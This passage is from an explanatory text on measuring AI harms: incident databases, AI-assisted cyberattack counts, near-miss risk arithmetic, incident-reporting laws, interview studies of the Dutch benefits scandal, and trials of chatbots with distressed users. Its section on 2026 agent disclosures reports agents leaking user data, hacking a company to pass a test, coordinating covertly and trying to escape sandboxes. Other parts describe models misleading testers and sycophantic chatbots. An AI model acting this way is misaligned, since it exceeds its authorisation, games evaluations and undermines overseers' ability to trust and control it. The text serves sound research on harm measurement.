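Where a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that she suffered for it. Their totals for each type of harm therefore include some harms that may not have happened. The effect is probably largest for fake political videos, because a news report can seldom show whether voters believed one. The rule matters less for the finding on malicious use, because coders can tell that a video was made to deceive people even if they don't know whether it did.

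Another coding rule may have affected the main result by exaggerating how often third parties are the victims. When an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by how many people a harm could reach. This favours harms to communities and society over harms to a single user.

### Who took responsibility afterwards

The AIID's founders hoped that companies would add their own accounts of what went wrong. Richards and colleagues checked whether companies had done so, using all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database on 10 March 2025. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed and by whether the developer and the deployer (whoever put the system to use) were known. They then read everything attached to the 48 incidents that editors had marked as having a response.

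Only five of the 163 reports marked as responses were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. In these statements, the companies promised improvement but did not explain what they had learned. Most of the others either quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often by blaming somebody else, or described what victims, schools and politicians had done.

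Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable company to blame does not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with responses. Only 48 incidents had responses, so chance could account for that gap. It is harder to attribute to chance the larger gap for incidents with no known developer or deployer, which made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with responses. Four in five of them involved deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). In one case, fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school. Parents organised meetings, police investigated, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images.

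These were other people's demands for action, since an unknown culprit can't issue a statement. The figure therefore measures public alarm more than accountability. It may also reflect timing, because editors only began marking responses in 2023, shortly before deepfakes became common.

Harm caused by governments drew fewer responses. Richards and colleagues found only one among the cases where a public body had deployed another organisation's system and harmed members of the public. In that case, Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. A caseworker's mistake in a benefits office would be even less likely to attract public or press attention.

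### Why a count is not a rate

The auditor at the benefits office could calculate that one claimant in 200 was wrongly flagged because she knew the office had checked 40,000 claims. Incident databases lack this denominator, the number of uses, users or hours against which harms are counted. If one chatbot has 30 entries and another has 10, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have ten times as many users and be much safer per user.

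The number of entries also depends on what gets reported:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

A change in any of the three changes the count, and it is hard to tell which one changed. For example, *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used or probably used AI, contains 289 attacks, five of them from 2023.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attack itself |
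|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At that pace, the list would include about 200 attacks for 2026, two and a half times the 2025 figure. If the share of attacks noticed and published stayed the same, the actual number of AI-assisted attacks grew by the same factor. If that share doubled, perhaps because security firms had started looking for signs of AI, the actual number grew by only a quarter. The list can't show which happened, and its compilers warn that it records "what got noticed and written up".

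The evidence that attackers used AI is rated "confirmed" for 146 of the 289 attacks, for instance because the AI provider saw it in its own records or investigators recovered the instructions given to the AI. Another 110 are rated "strong", meaning that a security firm inferred AI use, say from program code that looked machine-written. The other 33 are only "suspected". Only 57 of the attacks have two or more independent publishers as sources. Even a confirmed case doesn't show that the attackers would have failed without AI. In 197 cases AI only assisted a human, who might have managed alone.

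AI providers see much more misuse than becomes public. Anthropic examined 832 actors who had misused AI for cyber activity. It rated 33% of them as medium risk or higher in the first six months of the study and 56% in the next six months. Because these percentages have a denominator, they are better evidence of a trend than a bare count. But they cover only the actors Anthropic caught, and better detection of skilled attackers could produce the same rise.

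News coverage adds another selection effect because editors prefer surprising stories, so the first few cases of a new kind of harm are more likely to make headlines than later ones. Journalists can also report visible harms more easily than hidden ones. They can write about a fake video of a film star the day it appears, whereas students who cheat with AI try to keep it secret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that systems for generating video, voice and images now account for around half of reported incidents (its *AI Incident Tracker* gives the trend since 2022). These systems may cause half the harm, or their harm may be easier to report.

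The OECD tries to correct for the growth in coverage by measuring incidents as a share of all AI news. Its monitor shows this share falling, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks the shares of 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. This approach is useful for studying public attention, but it divides incidents by the amount of AI news rather than the amount of AI use. A month of headlines about AI companies' stock prices would lower the incident share even if just as many people were hurt.

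### The agent disclosures of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had done things nobody authorised. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, describes several. Agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. In the case that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the most severe, hundreds of agents coordinated on a message board and hacked the company Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test.

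Fortune (2026) reported further activity found by outside researchers. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with tasks. They had also written their queries, along with one user's access key, into a university's public web statistics. The researchers could find these traces because they were on public pages, and any count would miss agents that left no traces.

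Mills then reported a far larger number, citing sources who said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included attempts, some of them successful, to get round safeguards or escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, so safety engineers would call them near misses at most.

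In this case the number of test runs is roughly known. The companies conduct hundreds of thousands or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour produces a large total. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain runs, which would amount to 3,000 attempts in 200,000 such runs. A company that ran twice as many tests on an identical model would record twice as many attempts, and a newspaper might call that model twice as dangerous. The 1.5% can't be applied directly to ordinary use, because Anthropic designed those tests so that the model could not finish the task without escaping.

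Dividing the tens of thousands of incidents by the hundreds of thousands of runs would not give a valid incident rate either, because the incidents came from several organisations and from real use as well as tests, and one run may contain several incidents. Databases also differ in whether they count related events separately. The AIID, for example, has one entry for all 19 unauthorised actions that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took on the live internet in July 2026, while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing their hacking skills.

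Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's public documents and three from OpenAI's, but those numbers depend on how much detail each company chose to publish. METR also found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and included only the ones it thought most interesting. Readers can use the list to learn what agents are capable of, but not to estimate how often they do it.

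### Getting probabilities from records

Records can still support a probability if someone knows how many trials lie behind them. The simplest case is a harm that has not happened. Suppose a hospital tests an AI system on 1,000 patient files and it never recommends a dangerous dose. If the true chance of such a mistake is p per file, the chance of 1,000 files without one is (1 − p)^1,000. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

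(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

After seeing no dangerous doses in 1,000 trials, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of trials). That bound would still allow for 3,000 dangerous doses a year in a hospital group that handles a million files annually.

The calculation assumes that the files are independent and resemble those the system will process later. If the 1,000 files came from 20 patients with 50 near-identical files each, the hospital has in effect run 20 trials, and the bound rises to about 14%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. If they would catch only half, the bound doubles to 6 in 1,000. An incident database meets none of these conditions, so the absence of a harm from the AIID puts no limit on its rate.

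When accidents are rare but near misses are common, analysts can multiply two numbers. Suppose a company's agents get past their first safeguard 40 times a year, and one such event in 200 goes on to cause an accident:

40 × 1/200 = 0.2 accidents a year

That is one every five years on average, or about an 18% chance of at least one in any year. The company can estimate the 40 after a few months, without waiting five years for an accident. The 1/200 is harder to estimate. It might combine two remaining safeguards, a monitor that misses one attempt in ten and a human reviewer who misses one in twenty. But if the reviewer misses half of the attempts that the monitor misses, the fraction becomes 1/20 and the company should expect two accidents a year. Risk models for attacks with several stages have the same problem of dependence.

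The method also assumes that the company records every near miss and that the counted events resemble the ones that lead to accidents. If staff report only half the near misses, the expected rate doubles to 0.4. If the company encourages reporting and the count rises from 40 to 80, its agents haven't necessarily become more dangerous. The extra reports may be milder cases, for which 1/200 is too high. Nobody could yet supply a sensible fraction for the tens of thousands of agent incidents in Mills's report. An attempt to escape from a well-sealed sandbox may have almost no chance of hurting anyone, while the same attempt by an agent with internet access might have a considerable chance. Analysts would have to separate the two kinds of attempt before multiplying.

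The overlap between two incomplete databases can sometimes be used to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 50 appear in both. The first database contains a third of the second's incidents. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there were about 600, and half of them are in neither database. Biologists count fish in a lake this way. The method works only if being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out harms that no newspaper would cover.

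### Who has to report

Better data would have to come from people who know about harms before journalists do. *Position* (2024), a paper on classifying AI security incidents, explains that the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the European AI Office and national authorities. This requirement can also cover incidents in which an attacker manipulates an AI system. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report incidents too. According to TIME, both laws cover only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, adds reporting duties for the largest developers and creates an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents.

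High reporting thresholds spare regulators from handling many trivial reports, but they exclude most of the near misses that an analyst needs. Other industries have dealt with this by using more than one reporting channel. In the United States, airlines must report accidents, while pilots can tell NASA about their own mistakes in confidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels for AI. People report their own near misses more readily if they won't be punished, so a voluntary channel probably works best when it is run separately from the regulator that issues fines.

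*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, October 2026) proposed extending New York's system. The RAISE Act covers developers based on how much money and computing power they spend on training. Matias and Zhang would also consider how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. They point out that the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, can't see what happens to it afterwards. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices, and no developer's monitoring would have detected the worm.

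They therefore want reports from every company and organisation involved in putting a model to use. They also want common standards for what counts as an incident, less burdensome ways to report, and rules on conflicts of interest, because current law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They warn that the evidence itself may be unreliable, because training that rewards a model for results can also reward it for misleading testers and investigators, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this.

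The proposal would cover many harms that current laws do not, possibly including wrongful benefit stoppages. But a deployer can report only what it has recognised as a mistake. For eleven weeks, the benefits office thought it was looking at a possible fraud, and a reporting duty would not have corrected that. More reporters would also mean more reports of uneven quality, and without a denominator these would be as hard to interpret as news stories. A reporting form could include a field for how many times the organisation used the system in the same period. The benefits office could fill that in within a minute from its own files, but the developer of an open model would often not know the number.

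## Interviews and testimony from people harmed

A reporting form can show how many payments a benefits office stopped, but it has no field for what people did while they had no money, so researchers have to ask them. In an interview study, unlike a collection of complaints, researchers carefully choose whom they ask, what they ask and how they compare the answers.

For *Youth-Centered Intervention to Lower the Threshold to Municipal Support*, Lutkenhaus and van Ette (2026) interviewed ten young people whose families had gone through the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The city of Rotterdam, which commissioned the work, had to offer these families help but did not know who many of them were.

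### How an interview study works

Researchers usually choose interviewees for what they have experienced, a method called purposive sampling, because a random sample would rarely include the people they need to hear from. In the invented benefits office, 80 of the 40,000 claimants missed payments because of a wrong flag, so a random sample of ten claimants would have about a 2% chance of including one of them. Lutkenhaus and van Ette recruited through a WhatsApp message signed by a member of a support network for affected young people. Readers were more likely to trust that member than to trust the city.

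Most such interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer covers the same topics with everyone but follows up on what each person says. The Rotterdam interviews lasted about an hour and began with family, friends and childhood ambitions, so that participants could say what mattered to them before the scandal came up.

The researchers then code the transcripts, which means attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into themes. If the hospital cleaner said she left the office's next letter unopened for two days, a coder might label the passage "avoids mail". The passage about her unclaimed child supplement might be labelled "avoids benefits", and both labels could go under the theme "withdrawal from officials". Because another reader might choose different labels, careful teams use more than one coder. For Bo and colleagues' interviews with AI researchers, one author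 drafted the list of labels, two others coded independently, and the whole team agreed on the final themes.

Many researchers also take their findings back to participants and ask whether the findings match their experience. Lutkenhaus and van Ette did something similar with a rap video that two affected young people had written with a producer. Thirteen others watched and discussed it. They found the first half confronting because it resembled life at home, and one said that sharing the video took away some of the shame. But the producer led the discussion himself, which probably discouraged criticism.

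Researchers can stop interviewing when new conversations add few new codes, a point called saturation. In 2006 Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson reexamined 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria and found that the first twelve had produced nearly nine in ten of the codes. That is encouraging for small studies, but saturation only shows that more interviews with similar people would add little. Interviews with twelve claimants who had all won their appeals would soon reach saturation, but they might miss something that a claimant who never appealed could describe.

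### Who did what in the Dutch scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount afterwards. A scandal over these payments became public in 2018 and brought down the cabinet in January 2021. The harm was only partly caused by an algorithm, though the scandal is often cited as an example of algorithmic harm.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the algorithm that the tax authority used from 2013. It was trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain mistakes, and it scored each application on several dozen factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applications with low scores were approved automatically. Those with the highest scores went to an official, who was not told the reason for the score, and payments stopped in the meantime. The government told Amnesty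 that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, since citizenship affected the applicant's score.

Officials also chose targets without the model. The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020) describes how a special team investigated childcare agencies it suspected of fraud, and the tax authority stopped payments to whole groups of the agencies' clients before looking into any of them individually. Senior officials said 80% of these parents were in the wrong and 20% in the right, but no figures supported that ratio. In one case the authority pursued the parents even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency. Amnesty also describes how officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants after an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality.

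Other decisions determined what happened to a parent after selection.

| Decision | Who was responsible | Result for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| To check an application | The model, or officials pursuing a group | Payments could stop |
| To reclaim a whole year's benefit over one error | The tax authority, with the approval of the highest administrative court until October 2019 | A small mistake became a large debt |
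| To refuse a personal repayment plan | The tax authority, by default for debts above €3,000 | The parent had 24 months to pay |
| To omit a hardship clause from the law | Cabinet and parliament | Officials had little room for exceptions |

Under the "all or nothing" rule, a mother who received €12,000 for a year of childcare and failed to pay €300 of her own share would have had to repay the full €12,000, rather than just the missing €300. That is €500 a month for two years, although the money had already gone to the childcare agency. The law did not require this. In 2009 the government's own lawyer had advised that the authority could reduce the benefit instead, and called the strict reading only "arguable".

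The tax authority was reclaiming whole years of benefit before it had the model, so the model can't have caused that practice. Ignoring citizenship would have removed one source of discrimination from the model, but the parents it selected would still have faced the same debts. Under a proportionate rule, most mistakes would have cost parents little to correct, but foreigners would still have faced more checks. Amnesty itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and law"), blamed all three branches of government and found that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse.

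Amnesty worked from official documents, parliamentary debates and press reports. The 2020 inquiry questioned ministers, senior officials and other insiders under oath, and its remit did not cover the use of nationality in risk profiles. None of these reports is an interview study of parents, so they are better evidence of how the system worked than of how parents experienced it.

### Harms that an error rate would miss

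The model was meant to find inaccurate applications, so an auditor would count it as correct if it selected a mother who had forgotten a signature. It could have had a low error rate while the people it correctly selected lost their homes.

DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that the tax office ordered a parent named Gerda to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. As she and her partner fell behind, penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000. Another parent, a chef named Roger Derikx, said in DutchNews.nl's *The childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that a demand for €60,000 had ended his marriage. According to Amnesty, parents who asked what evidence was missing often got no answer, so they had no way to correct the mistake, and an error rate does not measure whether people can contest a decision.

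Some of the damage outlasted the accusation. One victim told the 2024 inquiry that most people around them had never known about it "and still don't", so journalists and neighbours could not have reported that person's shame. Michiel van Nispen (2024), presenting the inquiry's findings, said that nothing can repair the feeling that the rule of law did not apply to you. DutchNews.nl's *Families in tax office scandal "shocked" by repayment demands* (2026) reports that in February 2026 thousands of parents received letters asking them to repay, with interest, debts that the government had frozen in 2021.

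The Rotterdam interviews show how loss of trust leads to further harm. Participants remembered unopened letters at home, and one had only recently become able to open the mailbox without worrying. Several no longer applied for benefits they knew they were entitled to, like the invented cleaner who stopped claiming her supplement. In the government's statistics, such people look as if they don't need help. Some parents may also have lost their benefit in the first place because letters went unopened, since the tax authority could cut it to zero if they failed to answer a request for information.

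When asked about compensation, which is between €2,000 and €10,000 for children, one participant said, "Money comes and goes… But I will never get back time." Recording the damage in euros would make that harm look mostly repaid.

### Debt and the removal of children

Gerda's two daughters, both under 11, were taken into care. GGZ Totaal's *Toeslagenaffaire 1675 uithuisgeplaatste kinderen 555 zijn nog steeds niet thuis* gives a 2022 count of 1,675 children taken into care from families affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, just under 3% of the almost 60,000 children in those families. By early 2024 the figure was 3,104. Dutch institutions have used statistics, court files and interviews to investigate whether the scandal caused these removals.

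The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) split its investigation into a quantitative study of whether affected families had faced disproportionately many child protection measures and a qualitative study, covering twenty families, of why. The national statistics office, CBS, published the quantitative study as *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), which compared affected families with other families. The comparison matters because poor families may come to the attention of child protection more often anyway. But too few children had been removed from their homes for CBS to produce reliable results about removals.

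The judiciary commissioned a study of the files of 397 children removed from their homes. According to Skipr's *Rechtspraak wil meer aandacht voor schulden bij jeugdzorg*, the researchers found that financial problems were never the only reason for a removal. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, led by Mariëtte Hamer, also examined files, but it spoke with children and parents too. Its report, *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) ("Legacy of injustice"), came out days before the judiciary's. As quoted by Advocatie (2025), it concluded that the wrongful demands had played a large role in the families' problems and therefore in the removals.

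These two findings can both be true. Suppose a debt leads to an eviction, the eviction to violent quarrels, and the quarrels to a judge's order. The file will list the quarrels as the reason, perhaps with a line about debt, and it will be false that the judge issued the order "only because of money". But the parents will remember that the debt came first. The file might also record problems that began before the debt and that the parents prefer not to mention, so neither source is enough alone.

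The interviews cannot show how often debt led to removal, because the committee was studying families that had lost children. About 97% of the children in the 2022 count stayed at home, many of them presumably in families with large debts. Researchers would have to interview some of those families too, to learn how they differed from the families that lost children.

### What ten interviews can show

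Some AI safety researchers would dismiss ten interviews as anecdotes. How much they can show depends on the question. If a share p of a population has had some experience, and a researcher interviews ten people drawn at random, the chance of meeting at least one who has had it is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

| Share with the experience | Chance that ten interviews include it | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
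|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

Ten interviews will probably find the common experiences and miss most of the rare ones. This assumes that people talk about what happened to them. If 20% of people have had an experience but half of them keep it to themselves, the chance that at least one of ten participants mentions it falls from 89% to 65%. Trust between interviewer and participant therefore affects which experiences the interviews reveal.

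Ten interviews are almost useless for estimating a share of a population. Three of the ten young people in the Rotterdam study worked for the city or the tax service despite distrusting them. If the ten had been a random sample, the 95% range for the true share would run from about 7% to 65%. They were not, so the uncertainty is even greater. Lutkenhaus and van Ette sorted young people into groups by how ready they were to accept help, but say they had no data on the groups' sizes.

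A single well-documented case can show how a harm can happen. If one person stopped claiming a benefit because an earlier wrongful accusation had frightened her, then wrongful accusations can deter people from claiming, and repayment does not put everything right. Someone still has to check the case and run a survey to find out how many others there are.

Qualitative researchers also generalise, but usually to a theory rather than from a sample to a population. The methodologist Robert Yin calls this analytic generalisation, as opposed to statistical generalisation. A researcher might propose from the Rotterdam interviews that people avoid help when it comes from the institution that accused them. This theory predicts that the cleaner will avoid the benefits office but not her doctor, and that an independent adviser would reach more people like her than the office could. Researchers can test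 those predictions in another city or country without claiming that ten people in Rotterdam represent a wider population. The theory already needs refining, because the three interviewees who worked for the government avoided officials when claiming benefits but still dealt with them at work.

### Deepfakes and gig work

Interviews have also traced how other AI harms come about. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), the criminologist Asher Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia about fake sexual images of real people. Perpetrators tended to play down the harm, often as a joke. Some young men made the images partly to bond with friends, who admired them for it. This approval suggests working with groups of boys as well as removing images, but an incident database can hardly record it, even if it records the image and the victim. The perpetrators who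 volunteered may be unusual, and those who acted out of hatred may have been less willing to take part.

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) studied algorithmic management, in which software assigns, pays and disciplines workers. It drew on interviews with nearly a hundred American drivers, couriers and shoppers and on a separate survey of workers in Texas. Workers said they could not predict their pay because the companies did not disclose how they calculated it. They also described suddenly losing access to the app and then struggling to reach a person who could explain or reverse the decision. The Dutch parents had a very similar struggle, although the institution, law and software were different. That similarity supports a theory about decisions people cannot contest. It was right to use a survey to measure how little workers earned and interviews to learn how they came to accept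 it.

### Volunteers, memory and mistaken causes

People who agree to an interview differ from those who don't. Lutkenhaus and van Ette recruited through a support network, so they probably missed the young people who avoided all contact, whom the city most wanted to reach. People who had suffered little also had less reason to volunteer, so the bias could go either way. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate how common an experience is, but they can still document real pathways that volunteers describe.

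The reliability of memory is a harder problem, and it arose in the Dutch compensation scheme. The government has compensated 44,000 people, usually with at least €30,000. Many qualified because the tax authority had cut their benefit for not answering its letters and could not later show that it had asked them at least twice. The Auditdienst Rijk's *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026) later examined a database of letters sent. For 130 compensated parents, it found a logged request in every case and a logged reminder in 129. Six of the parents had said that they replied, but it found no reply from any of them within the deadline. The newspaper NRC has since reported, citing unnamed insiders, that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits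 scandal, sources say* (2026). The ministry answered that it could not tell without reassessing every file.

The audit is weaker evidence against the parents' memories than it first appears. The other 124 had received compensation because of a gap in the agency's files, regardless of what they remembered, and the database shows that ten of them had sent information. A log entry also shows only that a letter went out, and some families left letters unopened. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible minister accepted the database as correct and complete, but explained that it can miss replies not sent on the standard form and letters that parents handed in at a counter. The six parents' memories conflict with the records, and neither is conclusive.

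People remember some things better than others. A parent may well misremember whether a particular letter arrived in 2012, but she is unlikely to be wrong about losing her house. Interviewers can ask to see bank statements and court orders, and treat an account as more reliable where these documents support it.

Testimony is least reliable about causes that the speaker could not observe. Derikx believed that the tax office was looking for people who had dual nationality, moved a lot or lived in the wrong postcode. The model did use citizenship, so he was close on one point, but he could not know why the model or an official had picked him. Leysner, a mother described in a news report in the AI Incident Database, never found out why she was picked. The reason may have been her Surinamese roots, or that she had twins and so claimed more. The developers in METR's study made a related mistake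 when they misjudged how fast they would have worked without AI, and chatbot users face the same difficulty when they explain their own distress. An interviewer should therefore rely on a claimant for what happened after the flag, and on documents or the software for what caused the flag.

Researchers can also pick the quotations that suit them. Lutkenhaus and van Ette tried to guard against this by using a computer to map which words occurred together in the transcripts. Words for mother, father, brother and sister formed a cluster, which they took as support for the theme of a family under siege. But their own questions had asked about parents and siblings, so some of that cluster would have appeared whatever the participants thought. The city had also wanted a media project before anyone was interviewed about what would help. Better protections include a second coder, a published list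 of questions and a deliberate search for participants who contradict the theme. Statistical analyses need similar protections, since an analyst can just as easily choose the subgroup or time period that supports her case.

### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that ignoring people's testimony can wrong them and deprive others of knowledge. In one form, which she calls testimonial injustice, a listener believes a speaker less than they should because of prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. Her example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which convicts a black man despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth.

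Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of what happened to them, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit she had to give a reason, and the term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. She wrote that her reasons were personal, and the office turned her down.

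Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice fits part of the Dutch case. In weekly reports, officials treated parents' good faith as improbable. Prejudice is the obvious explanation for families with Caribbean roots, whom officials called an "Antillean nest". Other parents lost credibility only because they used a suspect childcare agency, which was unfair but doesn't quite fit Fricker's concept. Friends could be as sceptical as officials. One young man in Rotterdam recalled people telling him that the government would never do such a thing.

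The second concept explains less. One participant said that as a child everything "just happened to you", and learned only later that a large institutional failure was behind it. An advisory committee named the problem "institutional bias" in November 2019. But parents had mostly lacked information that the tax authority withheld, so they needed disclosure more than new concepts.

Fricker's claim that everyone loses knowledge when testimony is dismissed holds up well even where prejudice is doubtful. In December 2013 and June 2014, the social affairs minister received letters from and on behalf of affected parents describing how much they had to repay. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families. The ministers took these as isolated cases, and the "all or nothing" rule lasted until October 2019. A few letters were enough to show that the rule could ruin someone over a small mistake.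 The ministers could not have learned from them how many parents were in trouble, but they could then have ordered a count.

The argument does not establish how much weight testimony should get once it has been heard. When the government set up its compensation scheme, it decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter. According to NRC's sources, the responsible politicians knew about the log of letters and blocked its use, for fear of seeming to mistreat parents again. This rule can be defended for compensation, on the grounds that repeating the original wrong against a real victim is worse than paying someone who was not one. It would be a poor rule for a researcher counting how many parents the tax authority had wronged, who would need both the log and the parents' accounts.

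## Chatbots and users in mental distress, studied by every method

Since 2025, newspapers, clinics and courts have described people who became deluded or suicidal during long conversations with AI chatbots. A delusion is a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Some believed the chatbot was conscious, and others believed it had helped them make a great scientific discovery. Journalists call such cases "AI psychosis", although psychiatry has no such diagnosis. Like the parents in the Dutch benefits scandal, these people can describe what happened to them but cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have also tried nearly every other method, and some of their results seem to contradict each other.

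### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the largest count. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares amount to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. By February 2026 it had 900 million, so the same shares would be 630,000 and 1.35 million.

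OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially, because software designed to detect something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose that 500 in every million users really show signs of psychosis and the software finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, that adds about 500 people. The total would be about 900, or 0.09% of users, and most of those flagged would not show signs of psychosis.

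Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had made ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, several times OpenAI's 0.07%, so a service this large will have many ill users even if it harms nobody. Distress may also lead people to chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. The 0.07% therefore includes people who would have been ill anyway, along with any the chatbot made worse, and leaves out anyone it helped to stay well.

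OpenAI estimated that an update cut the rate of unsuitable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but this doesn't show whether fewer users became ill.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate the risk in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and about one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. These are shares of conversations, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's shares of weekly users. If every conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of being risky, a person who had 100 a month would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one risky conversation that month. In practice, the risky conversations are probably concentrated among fewer people. Users also rated conversations with moderate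 or severe potential for harm more favorably than average, which is worrying because companies use such ratings in training.

### Trials of warmth, long use and flattery

The trials of chatbots and wellbeing randomly assign people to different kinds of chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults and altered a language model internally to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy.

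The warm versions were more appealing at first, but much of the advantage wore off. People who had them still became more attached, scoring about six points higher out of 100 on sadness when the week's conversations ended. Their emotional health was no different from that of people with cold versions (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% range −0.05 to 0.05). Those who discussed personal matters ended the month slightly worse off than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

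Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles early dependence. They report a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. This is a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. When people discussed personal matters with a warm version, the number needed to harm fell to 11. "Harm" here means a pattern in questionnaire answers, and nobody diagnosed these people with an addiction.

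In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues report a four-week trial with 981 people, run in collaboration with OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or speak to ChatGPT and to discuss a particular kind of topic. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. The researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, which addresses the simplest form of reverse causation, but not the case of someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then spent her evenings with ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

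Flattery is easier to test because its effects appear within minutes. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. In a live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a franker one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

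In another experiment, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. This made no significant difference, and a warm, human style made none in a further experiment. The agreement itself seems to have had the effect, so a flattering friend might do the same, although friends are rarely available in the middle of the night. These participants were discussing quarrels, and researchers could not ethically encourage delusions to test whether agreement affects them in the same way.

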